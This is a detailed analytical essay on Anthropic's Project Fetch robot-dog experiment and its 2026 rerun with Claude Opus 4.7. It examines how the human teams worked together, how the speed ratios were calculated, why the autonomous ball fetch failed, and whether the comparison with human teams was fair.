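- Team Claude-less expressed confusion at twice the rate of Team Claude.
- Team Claude-less asked 44% more questions.

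The results on negative emotion and confusion fit what the observers saw, but counting words is a crude way to measure feelings, especially among programmers. Someone who says "error" or "failed" may be upset or just reading a message off the screen, and Team Claude-less probably saw more of those messages. The word counts also do not explain why the teams differed. A team that had Claude but failed to connect all morning might have sounded just as gloomy.

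The difference in questions may have more to do with how the teams worked. After some initial discussion, each member of Team Claude mostly worked with their own instance of Claude on a separate approach to the same goal. Team Claude-less discussed strategy in more depth and consulted one another more often. Anthropic suggests that Team Claude-less's members may have been more engaged with each other.

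A simpler reading is that Team Claude's members typed some of their questions to Claude, and the recordings captured only what people said aloud. A member of Team Claude who wanted to know how to decode the video could have asked Claude silently, while a member of Team Claude-less had to ask a colleague or search the web. The recordings support the claim that Team Claude's members asked each other fewer questions, but the team may have asked just as many in total, or more.

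Talking less can make it harder for a team to coordinate. Each person on Team Claude had their own instance of Claude, so it was in effect a team of eight, but none of the four instances was assigned to track the whole team's work. An instance that knew what everyone was doing might have pointed out that the nearly finished localization program needed only a small fix. Anthropic notes that Claude was built to work with one person at a time rather than to organize a team, and that developers could change this.

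Anthropic also connects the difference in teamwork to interviews with its wider staff. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers and 53 in-depth interviews, which began in August 2025, the month of the robot experiment. Briefly's *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work* quotes the finding that some employees collaborated less with colleagues as they collaborated more with AI. This matches what happened on Team Claude, though both studies looked at the same unusual company, whose staff took up AI early.

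### Working without Claude, and learning less with it

All the participants used Claude every day at work, and every member of Team Claude-less remarked on how strange it felt to lose it. Some said the experience made them feel their coding skills were less sharp than before. Claude Code had come out only six months earlier, so if they were right, the change had been quick. They may also have been judging themselves harshly after a frustrating morning with unfamiliar hardware. Part of the gap between the teams may have come from suddenly losing a familiar tool, and Anthropic expects the gap would be smaller among people less used to AI.

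Participants on both teams also guessed that Team Claude-less would do better on a quiz about the software library they had used. Nobody gave them one, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes several experiments on whether people learn less when they use AI. In one, Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn a new library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster at the work. Screen recordings suggested that engineers who engaged with the material while using AI retained more than those who delegated the work to it.

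Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall effect in an experiment with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without the assistant, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

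These results conflict less than they appear to. In both experiments, people seemed to learn more when they used AI to understand the work than when they used it to avoid the work. The pattern is only suggestive, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and keen learners may have asked for more explanations.

Team Claude's day looks more like delegation. Claude wrote most of the program that drove the robot, and the team was competing on time, so it had little reason to stop and study the library. The participants' guess is therefore plausible. But it could be wrong, because Team Claude-less spent much of its day on approaches that did not work and may have learned more about those than about the library.

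## How was the rerun done, and how much faster was Claude?

Claude Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four programming tasks that both human teams had completed in 2025. Team Claude had needed 181 minutes and Team Claude-less 361, so Claude was about 19 and 38 times faster, respectively. Including ball detection, which only Team Claude had finished, Claude took 12 minutes 7 seconds and the team took 264 minutes, so Claude was about 22 times faster. Anthropic's "about 20 times faster" is a fair rounding of the two comparisons with Team Claude. Claude was at least ten times faster on each of the five tasks.

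### How Anthropic ran the trials

Ilie and colleagues ran three trials of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and timed each task. They judged Claude's success by looking at the result and deciding whether it was good enough, without calculating a score. This is easy for the camera, since a picture either appears on the laptop or doesn't. Localization and ball detection require more judgement, because a plot can be slightly off and a detector can miss the ball in some frames, and the researchers don't give a pass mark for either. The times therefore measure how quickly Claude reached a result that the researchers accepted, not how good the result was. The human times have the same limitation, since Team Claude-less got full credit for a control program that showed only occasional still images.

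The trials used two separate settings, "adaptive thinking" and maximum "effort". Thinking is text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. Some earlier models had a fixed budget for it. Opus 4.7 decides at each step whether to think and for how long, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026). For example, it might reason at length about why the lidar isn't sending data, then run a routine command without thinking.

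Effort affects everything the model produces, including its explanations and the commands it runs. It has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh ("extra high") and max. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* defines max as having no limit on token use. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and a model generates its output one token at a time, so more tokens usually mean a longer wait and a higher bill.

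Claude Code runs Opus 4.7 at xhigh by default, and Anthropic doesn't recommend max for everyday programming. It suggests max for uses such as finding the upper limit of what a model can do, and warns that the setting brings diminishing returns and makes the model more prone to overthinking. Max was therefore a sensible choice for this experiment, though not an obvious one for speed. At a lower setting, Claude might have finished sooner, or it might have made more mistakes and taken longer to fix them. Ilie and colleagues report results only at max. They also give no token counts or costs, so readers can't work out what Claude's 12-minute run cost.

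### What the researcher did

The researcher in the rerun had four jobs: plugging the laptop into the robot, entering the first prompt, approving Claude's commands, and approving each move to the next task. None of these jobs involved programming, but each could have affected the result.

Plugging in the cable made the physical connection but left open which software to use and how to get data through the connection, choices that had held up Team Claude-less for a whole morning. Ilie and colleagues do not say what the laptop already had installed. This could change the times by several minutes, because installing a large package such as ROS 2 can take longer than Claude's average time for a whole task.

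The prompt may also have helped, but Ilie and colleagues do not give its wording. Anthropic advises users of Opus 4.7 to specify the task fully in the first message, including its purpose, constraints, relevant files and acceptance criteria. A prompt that identified the robot and described a finished localization plot would have given Claude more information than a bare request to get the robot running. The human teams also knew their tasks, so a clear description of the goal would have been fair, but a tip about the best way to connect would have given Claude an unfair advantage.

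Approving commands is a normal part of using Claude Code. In manual mode, the program asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In automatic mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead of the user. Ilie and colleagues do not name the mode they used, but the researcher's role fits manual mode. Approving each command is a reasonable precaution with a robot that moves as soon as a command arrives, because a person who reads the command first might catch one like the instruction that sent Team Claude's robot towards the other team's table.

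The published times may also include time the researcher spent approving commands. Ilie and colleagues do not say how many approvals there were or whether the clock kept running during them. If it did, Claude's own working time was shorter than the published figures. For example, if the researcher approved 40 commands and spent three seconds on each, the approvals would have taken two minutes. Claude's own time for the five tasks would then be 10 minutes 7 seconds, which would make it 26 times faster than Team Claude instead of 22.

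The last job, approving the move to the next task, meant that a person helped decide when Claude had finished. If the researcher had withheld approval because a plot looked wrong, Claude would have known to look for an error. Ilie and colleagues do not report that this happened, and their description of the researcher's limited role suggests that it didn't.

The rerun left out the two tasks in which a person steers the robot, and Claude finished all six of the others except autonomous fetch. Leaving out the task with the manufacturer's controller loses very little, because Team Claude was faster at it in 2025 without using Claude. The team happened to get the only standalone controller, while Team Claude-less had to download an app and steer from a phone, according to a footnote in Anthropic's 2025 report.

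### The times

Ilie and colleagues give total times for the four tasks that both teams finished and for all five timed tasks. The ball detection times in the table below are the differences between those totals.

| Tasks | Team Claude-less | Team Claude | Opus 4.7 alone | Ratio to Team Claude-less | Ratio to Team Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lidar, control program and localization | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s | 37.7 | 18.9 |
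| Ball detection (by subtraction) | Did not finish | About 83 min | About 2 min 32 s | None | About 33 |
| All five | Did not finish | 264 min | 12 min 7 s | None | 21.8 |

The ball detection row is based on the assumption that both of Claude's totals are averages over the same three trials. Ilie and colleagues say this only of the 12 minutes 7 seconds, but they probably calculated the other total the same way. If they did, ball detection was one of Claude's best results relative to the people. Team Claude had lost some time on this task by choosing to train a detector on green balls.

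The ratios for the four shared tasks are ratios of total times, although Ilie and colleagues describe them as what Claude achieved "on average". The average of the separate task ratios can be quite different. Suppose a team needs 100 minutes for one task and 10 minutes for another, while Claude needs 2 minutes and 1 minute. Claude is 50 times faster at the first task and 10 times faster at the second, for an average of 30. But the total times are 110 minutes and 3 minutes, which gives a ratio of about 37.

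This is because a ratio of totals weights each task's ratio by its share of Claude's time. In the example, the first task takes up two thirds of Claude's time, and two thirds of 50 plus one third of 10 is about 37. In the real figures, ball detection took about 21% of Claude's time, at a ratio of about 33, and the other four tasks took 79%, at a ratio of 18.9. The weighted average is 21.8.

Claude was 18.9 times faster than Team Claude on a weighted average of the four shared tasks, so on its weakest task it was at most 18.9 times faster. Ilie and colleagues say that Claude was at least ten times faster on every task, so its weakest result against Team Claude was between 10 and 19 times faster. No single task therefore accounts for the whole lead.

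The speed ratios are less precise than they look. Claude's total time for the five tasks is so short that one extra minute would lower its ratio against Team Claude from 21.8 to 20.1, while an extra minute for Team Claude would raise it by less than 0.1. The comparison with Team Claude-less depends heavily on the hours that team spent trying to get data out of the robot. If it had found a working connection an hour sooner, Claude would have been about 31 times faster instead of 38. It is a separate question whether a ratio between an AI model and a team of beginners is a meaningful measure at all.

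Claude took nine and a half minutes in total for four tasks, an average of about 2 minutes 24 seconds each, but some coverage reported the total as its time per task. The introduction to the post by Ilie and colleagues originally dated the human experiment to August 2024, while also describing it as less than a year old. Anthropic corrected the date on the day of publication, but two days later the wrong one still appeared in InternetUA's *Claude перевершив людей у керуванні робопсом* (2026), a Ukrainian news item whose title means "Claude outdid people at controlling a robot dog". The error more than doubles the time Claude appears to have needed to improve, from ten months to 22.

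### How much code Claude wrote

Claude wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 for Team Claude and 1,136 for Team Claude-less. Ilie and colleagues treat this as evidence of Claude's efficiency, since it did at least as well as either team with almost ten times less code than Team Claude. But Team Claude's total included its side projects, and Claude wrote just 91 lines (8%) fewer than Team Claude-less. InternetUA wrongly reported that Claude's code was ten times smaller than that of the human teams in general.

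The comparison with Team Claude-less is slightly better for Claude than the 8% suggests, because Claude finished a ball detector and Team Claude-less did not. But lines of code are a rough measure, since adding comments or spreading a calculation over several lines makes a program longer, and relying on a library makes it shorter. Anthropic notes that Claude may write more comprehensive comments at higher effort levels, so the max setting could have made its programs longer than they needed to be. Ilie and colleagues do not say whether the 1,045 lines are an average over the three trials, or whether they include Claude's unsuccessful attempts at autonomous fetch.

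The figures suggest that writing code quickly was not enough to make a team fast. Team Claude also had an AI model writing code, and produced far more of it than Opus 4.7, but took 181 minutes on tasks that Opus 4.7 finished in under ten.

Ilie and colleagues point to two other differences. The people struggled to choose among the ways of getting data from the robot's sensors, while Opus 4.7 quickly identified the best one. Much of Claude's code also worked the first time, which was not true of either human team. Both differences would save a lot of time. Someone who picks an unsuitable library may spend an hour installing it, writing a test program and working out why no data arrive, then give up with nothing to show for it. This explanation is convincing, though it rests on the researchers' observations. They do not report how many approaches Claude tried or what share of its programs failed.

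### How consistent the results were

Claude's times varied little between trials, except that one of the three ball detection trials took substantially longer than the other two. Ilie and colleagues think this was probably because Claude chose an outdated object detection algorithm and then had to work around it.

They do not name the algorithm or explain why Claude chose it. A language model may favour older methods because it has learned from more text about them. Human programmers can make the same mistake when they search the web, since old tutorials stay online for years. The choice slowed Claude by a few minutes at most. It averaged about 2 minutes 32 seconds for ball detection, so its three trials took about 7 minutes 36 seconds in total. If two of them had taken a minute and a half each, for example, the slow one would have taken just over four and a half minutes, three times as long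 as the others but still 18 times faster than Team Claude.

Ilie and colleagues describe the variation as small "in absolute terms", but a difference of 30 seconds would be a large share of a task that takes one or two minutes. This hardly affects the comparison with people who needed hours. It would matter more when comparing two AI models that both finish in a couple of minutes, because three trials might not be enough to tell which is faster.

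Ilie and colleagues conclude that Claude is "now quite reliable" at the tasks it can do. Claude completed all five tasks in all three trials, which would be unlikely if it often got stuck. However, a model that failed a particular task one time in five would still complete it three times in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The trials are good evidence that Claude's success was not a fluke, but because they repeated the same tasks on one type of robot, they are weaker evidence of how often it would succeed with a different robot, a worse network connection or a ball that was harder to see.

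### Why Anthropic did not report a stronger model

Opus 4.7 was not the most capable model Anthropic had when it ran the experiment. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and acknowledged that it did not match Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of safety concerns.

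Ilie and colleagues say they chose Opus 4.7 because it was their most advanced model outside the Mythos class. They also ran preliminary trials with Mythos Preview, but found that these would not give a like-for-like comparison with other models. They attribute this to how they had set up the experiment and how Anthropic served the model. Serving a model means running it on a company's computers and sending its output to users.

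The footnote does not go into detail, but serving could distort a timed test because the time depends on the computers running the model as well as on the model itself. If one model's output arrives at half the speed of another's, it can take much longer over a task even if it makes the same decisions and writes the same code. A queue for a heavily used model would have a similar effect. It makes sense to leave out times that depend on serving speed or queues, especially when the main result is a ratio of times.

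Ilie and colleagues also don't report whether Mythos Preview completed each task, though a slow or unusual connection to the model would be less of a reason to leave that out. Nor do they say whether it was faster or slower than Opus 4.7. They write that "the latest Claude models" still struggled to move the beach ball precisely, but they don't say whether Mythos Preview was one of them.

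## Why could Claude still not make the dog fetch the ball?

In the 2026 rerun, Claude got the robot behind the ball and lined it up with the home patch, but failed to push the ball back. Ilie and colleagues describe its pushes as poorly controlled. Team Claude had got stuck at the same point in 2025.

The 2025 participants did better with a handheld controller and, after some practice, could steer the robot to nudge the ball gently back to the patch. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the participants also programmed the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The robot itself was therefore probably not the obstacle, though Ilie and colleagues do not say how long the researcher took, how often the program worked or whether the robot had extra equipment.

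### Why a ball is hard to push

If the robot touches the ball at a single point without friction, the force pushes the ball along the line from that point through its centre. Suppose the robot walks straight towards the patch and hits a ball with a radius of 20 centimetres at a point 5 centimetres left of centre. The ball goes off to the right at about 14.5 degrees (the angle whose sine is 5 ÷ 20). When it has moved 3 metres in the direction of the patch, it is about 0.8 metres (3 × tan 14.5°) off to the side.

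An error of 5 centimetres is easy to make because the robot's estimate of its own position drifts, its body sways, and a swinging leg may hit the ball in the wrong spot.

Keeping the robot in contact with the ball does not help if the robot walks straight ahead. Once the ball is slightly to the right, every step pushes it further right. If we again assume that there is no friction, and that the ball stays in contact and moves only when the robot pushes it, the sideways error doubles about every 14 centimetres the robot walks. If the error starts at 1 centimetre, the ball slips off to the side after about 74 centimetres.

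The strength of the push matters too. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a rolling ball slowed on the floor where they tested a humanoid robot. It lost about 0.1 metres per second every second, so a ball on that floor has to start at about 0.77 metres per second to stop after 3 metres. The stopping distance grows with the square of the starting speed, so a ball that starts 10% faster rolls 63 centimetres too far. A beach ball on a warehouse floor or fake grass will slow at a different rate, which a programmer would have to measure by testing.

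### Correcting the push

The usual solution is closed-loop control, in which the program keeps observing the ball and corrects the robot's next movement. People with a hand controller do this naturally. Ilie and colleagues describe how the participants noticed when the ball went off course, worked out how the error related to their last command, and adjusted the next one. They add that people are good at this once they have learned from some mistakes.

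A simple way to program it is to make the correction proportional to the error, as in the approach to the ball. The program calculates a line from the patch through the ball and measures how far the robot is from that line. The robot then steps towards the line at a speed of

sideways speed = gain × distance from the line

where the gain is a number that the programmer chooses. With a gain of 3 per second, a robot that is 5 centimetres off the line steps sideways at 15 centimetres per second. If it is also walking forward at 0.3 metres per second, the ball is drifting away at about 7.5 centimetres per second, so the error shrinks at the difference, 7.5 centimetres per second. After one second, only about 1 centimetre is left. With a gain below 1.5, the ball would drift away faster than the robot corrected.

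This only works if the program's information about the ball is recent. At the same walking speed and gain, a delay of more than about 0.4 seconds between the image and the movement makes the robot overcorrect and swing more and more widely from side to side. A lower gain allows a longer delay, but no gain works at this speed if the delay exceeds about 0.67 seconds. People react to what they see in roughly a quarter of a second, so they are within the limit. Halving the walking speed doubles the allowable delay, which may be one reason the participants succeeded with gentle nudges.

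The robot's camera is also least useful during the push, when the ball no longer fits in the picture. Ji, Margolis and Agrawal (2023) explain in *DribbleBot* that a conventional camera on a small robot's body cannot locate even an 18-centimetre ball at such close range. A person standing in the room can see the robot and the ball the whole time. This difference may partly explain why Claude's pushes were worse than the participants', but Ilie and colleagues do not report what camera data Claude had during the push.

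### Writing a controller or choosing each move

A language model can control a robot by writing a controller that then runs on its own, or by choosing each move itself based on the latest sensor data. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), an overview of AI agents in robotics, calls the first approach "code to control".

The second way is much slower. If the model takes 4 seconds to choose a move, a ball rolling at a steady 0.5 metres per second travels 2 metres in that time. Even if the ball slowed down as it did on Shao and colleagues' floor, it would travel 1.2 metres. A controller that runs 20 times a second can respond after the ball has moved 2.5 centimetres.

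Researchers therefore often use the model to write the controller. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that having a model reason about every action is expensive and slow. Their coding agent chooses the moves at first, then turns what worked into a program that can run without it. The agents in *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) also write and improve programs on real robots, and leave the fast control to those programs. Choosing each move also requires the model to understand its surroundings, and Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* that even newer Claude models often misunderstood theirs when controlling a simulated robot.

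Ilie and colleagues do not say whether Claude wrote a program to fetch the ball or chose each move itself. The human teams had to write a program, so Claude probably did too. In that case, Claude's thinking time did not slow the pushes, and the problem was in the program or the data it received. The program might have pushed the ball without checking where it went, corrected too late, or lost track of the ball at close range. If Claude instead chose each move itself, its thinking time alone could explain the failure.

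The robot can avoid the need for fast reactions, however, by giving the ball a short nudge, waiting for it to stop, lining up again and repeating. If a nudge sends the ball 14.5 degrees off course, it is only about 13 centimetres to the side after half a metre, and the robot can aim again. On Shao and colleagues' floor, a ball that starts at about 0.32 metres per second rolls half a metre and stops after about 3 seconds. Ji and colleagues mention earlier soccer robots that let the ball come to rest before each kick. Team Claude-less's operator may have done something similar in 2025, because they brought the ball back using only occasional still images from the robot.

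A fairly simple program might therefore have been enough to fetch the ball, at least on a floor where the ball stops reasonably soon. Either Claude did not try this method, or it could not make the nudges gentle and accurate enough. Ilie and colleagues' description is too short to tell which.

### How roboticists handle balls

DribbleBot is an influential control policy that Ji and colleagues trained to dribble a ball with the older Unitree Go1. The user specifies the *ball's* speed and direction, and the policy sets target positions for the robot's twelve joints 50 times a second. Ji and colleagues point out that dribbling is hard to express as commands for moving the robot's body, which is the kind Team Claude used in Project Fetch.

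Ji and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, over about 7 billion steps and 48 hours. They varied the ball's weight and how strongly the ground slowed it down, since a ball can roll away from the robot on pavement but soon stops on grass. They also changed the ball's speed at random, added errors and delays to its measured position, and sometimes moved it suddenly. To see the ball up close, the real robot used two fisheye cameras with a very wide field of view, one facing forward and one facing down.

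One of their tests was quite similar to fetch. The robot had to dribble the ball forward at 1.5 metres per second for 10 seconds, stop it for 5 seconds, and dribble it back to the starting line. It succeeded in all four attempts on each surface: tile, grass and sand. A version trained without the changes in ground resistance failed twice on sand after missing a kick during the turn. Even the full system could lose a fast ball on smooth ground if it missed an attempt to stop it.

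*DexDribbler* (2024) took a policy that controls the joints and added guidance on how the body should move. Zhu and colleagues then got dribbling to work on a Go2, using a downward-facing fisheye camera on its head. Their software combined two estimates of the ball's distance, one from its apparent size and one from the angle of the camera. The robot moved the ball across gravel in five of five attempts, up a ramp in four of five, and down a ramp and down steps in three of five each. A person still used a remote controller to tell it where to take the ball. A Go2 can therefore control a ball well, but the researchers thought it needed a better view than the standard camera provides.

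Much of the newest work uses humanoid robots, and the results are still uneven:

- Shao and colleagues trained one policy to move, dribble, trap and kick. In simulation, the direction of the dribbled ball was off by 3.8 degrees on average. On the real robot it was off by 16.5 degrees, even though external motion-capture cameras tracked the ball.
- *Vision-Based Dribbling for Humanoid Soccer via Privileged Representation Learning* (2026) describes a policy that uses only depth images. In simulation, it always succeeded at dribbling to a target with nothing in the way, but in only 46% of attempts against an opponent who was trying to get the ball.
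- *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports a success rate of more than 50% at kicking a rolling ball, as long as the ball was moving at less than 0.5 metres per second.

Shao and colleagues think the difference between simulation and reality comes partly from the ball. Their simulated ball was rigid, but a real inflated ball changes shape when the robot hits it, and the real robot's kicks sent the ball off faster than intended. A beach ball is usually even softer, so a program that treats it as a hard sphere could have the same problem.

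These tasks are mostly harder than Project Fetch, which had no opponent and no time limit on the push. They do not show that Claude needed a trained policy, but they make it less surprising that the push was the hardest part of the project. Even specialists with days of simulated training and extra cameras have trouble controlling a ball precisely.

### Would more time and scaffolding be enough?

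Ilie and colleagues think it "very likely" that current Claude models could program the fetch with more time and additional scaffolding, meaning the tools, instructions and ready-made routines that people put around a model. The researcher's success partly supports this, because it shows that someone with the right knowledge could write the program. But Ilie and colleagues report no trial in which Claude had the extra time or scaffolding.

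They also do not say what scaffolding they have in mind, and the type matters a lot. A record of the ball's position during each push would help Claude find its own mistakes, while a finished dribbling policy would leave Claude with little to do except switch it on. *SimEX* (2026) notes that when a model writes robot code in one pass, without trial and error on the robot, the result often depends on carefully designed routines that the user provides.

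There is good evidence that repeated attempts help. In *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026), the newer model Claude Fable 5 wrote programs for pushing letter-shaped blocks and improved them over 14 versions. The resulting controller predicted the effects of possible pushes before choosing one, and outperformed a classical pushing method. But the blocks stop when the pushing stops, so the task is closer to the nudge-and-wait method than to dribbling.

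Huang and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated humanoid on a task called Football. The programs their agent wrote after 2 practice runs succeeded in 40% of tests, while those it wrote after 32 succeeded in 98.3%. The agent had considerable help, including three demonstrations by a human operator and ready-made software that turned its instructions into balanced movement.

An agent could also train a policy instead of writing the pushing rules itself. In *ELEVATE* (2026), an agent does this for a four-legged robot that handles objects. When failures suggest the robot lacks a physical skill, the agent sets up reinforcement learning from templates the researchers supply, then adds the new controller to its collection. Controllers trained in simulation succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts in one set of tests on a real robot and 16 of 20 in another. Nobody has shown that this system can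 handle a rolling ball, but it makes a trained pushing policy a realistic option.

In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?*, Juhasz and Pfister (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write navigation programs for a simulated Go2 in a maze. When they blocked the shortest route partway through, seven of eight programs still completed all four trips. When they also gave the model a research paper on efficient route replanning, only two of eight did. They suspect that the model gave too much weight to the paper's goal of efficiency and too little to finishing the trips. With so few programs, the result is only preliminary, but it suggests that giving Claude papers on dribbling might not have been enough for it to make the dog fetch the ball.

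Anthropic's prediction seems reasonable if it means that Claude could eventually program a successful fetch. It is less clear that Claude could do so as quickly and reliably as it did the other tasks, which Ilie and colleagues say they will watch for next. Practice with a robot takes time. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, a single Claude Code agent took 13.7 hours to use up 48 practice runs of making toast with a simulated robot, or about 17 minutes per run. At that pace, 32 practice fetches would take about nine hours, compared with 12 minutes for the five tasks Claude finished in the rerun. With a real robot, someone may also have to put the ball back after each failed attempt. Anthropic does not appear to have published another attempt at the fetch with a newer model, so the prediction is still untested.

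## Is the comparison with the human teams fair?

The comparison is fair as a test of whether Claude is faster than beginners, because its lead over both teams is too large for the flaws in the timing to explain. But Anthropic did not time anyone who already knew how to program the robot, and such a person might have finished the tasks about as quickly as Claude. The evidence on reliability is weak because it comes from three trials that Anthropic ran and judged itself.

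### Who took part

None of the eight participants specialized in robotics. According to a footnote in Anthropic's 2025 report, a couple of them had entered Lego robotics competitions in high school, which seems to be the most robotics experience anyone had. But they were researchers and engineers at an AI company, so they could program much better than most people.

Anthropic's staff were too skilled by the standard of one paper and not skilled enough by that of another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a way of comparing AI systems with humans, recommends a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most adults would probably not have connected a laptop to the robot at all. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, treats experts as often the most informative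 comparison, because people tend to regard expert performance as the threshold for high competence.

Beginners made sense in 2025, when Anthropic wanted to know how much Claude could help people without robotics training. They are less suitable for the rerun, whose main result compares Claude's speed with people's. A reader who sees "the fastest human team" could easily forget that there were only two teams, and that neither had programmed a robot like this before.

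Having only one team with Claude and one without is a serious problem for the 2025 result. If Claude had made no difference, the team with Claude would still have been faster about half the time. Team Claude saved time where one would expect an AI model to help, which makes a real effect more likely. But the two-to-one difference is not strong evidence by itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that the sample was too small.

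The small sample matters much less for the rerun. Two teams of beginners could easily differ by a factor of two, but bad luck could explain Claude's lead only if a typical team were about 20 times faster than Team Claude, which is hard to believe.

Another objection is that Team Claude-less had just lost a tool its members used every day, which could well have slowed them down. This does not affect the comparison with Team Claude, which kept the tool and still took 22 times as long as Opus 4.7.

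### How long would an expert need?

Anthropic could probably have found experts to test. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that academic researchers widely use Unitree's four-legged robots, and describes a George Mason University laboratory that has four. But nobody seems to have published times for an experienced Go2 developer on these five tasks.

An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience, who programmed the autonomous fetch, could have served as a comparison on the other tasks, but Ilie and colleagues give no times for this person on them. The fetch is the only task in either experiment that compares Claude with someone more experienced, and that person did better.

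An expert would save most of the time the human teams spent choosing how to connect. Someone who already knows the settings that the University of Southampton gives its Go2 users might connect in a few minutes. An expert with ready-made programs for steering, localization and ball detection already installed might finish some of the tasks almost as fast as they could type the commands.

The best numbers on how much familiarity helps come from ordinary software work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organization METR compared how long maintainers of an internal software project and outside contractors took to resolve the same issues. The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. On the four issues for which METR has both times, the maintainers needed 35 minutes in total and the contractors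 356, about ten times as long. The contractors often did not know the project's tools, much as Anthropic's participants did not know the robot's.

If an expert had a similar advantage over Team Claude on the five tasks, Claude's lead would shrink a lot:

| Expert's speed compared with Team Claude | Expert's time | Claude's lead over the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 264 min | 21.8 times |
| 5 times faster | 53 min | 4.4 times |
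| 10 times faster | 26 min | 2.2 times |
| 18 times faster | 15 min | 1.2 times |

Four software issues are a weak basis for a claim about robots, so these figures only show what is plausible. The maintainers also knew the exact code they were fixing, which is a bigger advantage than general experience. Team Claude had an AI model to fill some of the gaps in its knowledge, so an expert's advantage over that team may have been smaller.

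There is also evidence that experts can be slow. *CaP-X* (2026) tested AI models on programming robot arms, and seven of its researchers wrote programs using the same basic commands as the models. Each had at least two years of robot programming experience. They needed a few hours to get an arm to lift or stack a cube, and two to three weeks for tasks such as putting a peg in a hole. But they kept improving their programs until the programs worked reliably, with an average success rate of 88.5%. Project Fetch used a much easier standard, since the clock stopped at the first acceptable result.

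In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) timed four professional programmers of industrial robots on shorter jobs. The programmers worked at a German company and each had at least seven years of experience. The 14 jobs they finished without AI took 13 to 44 minutes each, 25 on average. The tasks and robots differed from those in Project Fetch, but the times suggest that even one routine programming job can take a professional longer than Claude needed for all five of its tasks.

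The same study also gives reason to doubt that the uplift in the 2025 experiment would extend to experts. Each programmer worked both with and without an AI agent, which reduces the effect of differences between people, though one missed the second of the two days. They finished 14 of 21 jobs within the time limit without AI, but only 4 of 21 with it. The agent used Claude Code as its harness but ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model far weaker than Opus 4.7. The result is therefore little evidence about Claude, but it does show that an AI agent can slow down experts.

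A proper expert baseline is possible. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, researchers recruited 24 experts and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted every task, with the same time and computing budgets, and the best attempt counted as the human score. A similar baseline for Project Fetch would be the fastest time among a few Go2 developers, each using the same robot and laptop as Claude.

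### What the stopwatches measured

Anthropic's totals add up the times for separate tasks, but Team Claude-less worked on the lidar and other tasks at the same time. If two hours of the lidar work overlapped with other timed tasks, the team needed 241 minutes for its four tasks instead of 361, and Claude was about 25 times faster instead of 38. The lidar work might also have taken less time if all four team members had worked on it.

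Claude would still be well ahead even if each human team had worked on all its tasks at once. A team cannot finish four tasks in less time than the longest one takes, and the longest must take at least a quarter of their combined time. Team Claude-less therefore needed at least 90 minutes, more than nine times as long as Claude. Team Claude spent about 83 minutes on ball detection alone, nearly seven times as long as Claude spent on all five tasks. The tasks must have overlapped much less than this, since nobody could do the later ones before the robot was connected.

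Claude's lead looks even larger when measured in hours of human work. If all four members of Team Claude worked on the tasks for the full 264 minutes, they put in 17.6 hours, about 87 times the roughly 12 minutes put in by the researcher who approved Claude's commands. This ratio is an upper limit, because some members were busy with side projects and any overlap between tasks counts the same person's time twice. Four people sharing one robot do not work four times as fast as one person, so a single good programmer might have needed far fewer than 17.6 hours.

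The hint that Team Claude-less received probably makes Claude's lead over that team look smaller than it should.

Claude had advantages of its own. The researcher's help with the cable and the order of the tasks cannot have saved much time, because plugging in a cable takes a minute or so and the human teams also worked through set stages. Software already on the laptop could have saved more. If Claude had needed another ten minutes to install something, its lead over Team Claude would have fallen from 22 times to 12.

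### Who judged the results

Anthropic benefits when Claude does well, and its own staff decided whether each of Claude's results was good enough. They could have been too lenient, though there is no sign that they were. They reported the failed fetch and the outdated detection algorithm, and Anthropic's staff had also run and timed the human teams. But outsiders cannot check the staff's judgments without Claude's code.

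A score would have helped the comparison. In Fares and Herbold's study, the head of the programming team rated each solution from 1 to 5 on whether it worked, whether it followed the company's standards and whether colleagues could read it. An automatic checker also looked for violations of the standards. The ratings were still imperfect, because the head of the team knew which solutions came from the AI agent.

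Testing Claude's programs under new conditions would also have helped. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test by an independent company. Each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid robot and keeps only its notes and code. The company then scores it on ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. Project Fetch could have tried the ball detector in another room or with another ball, which would have been useful given Team Claude's trouble with the green grass.

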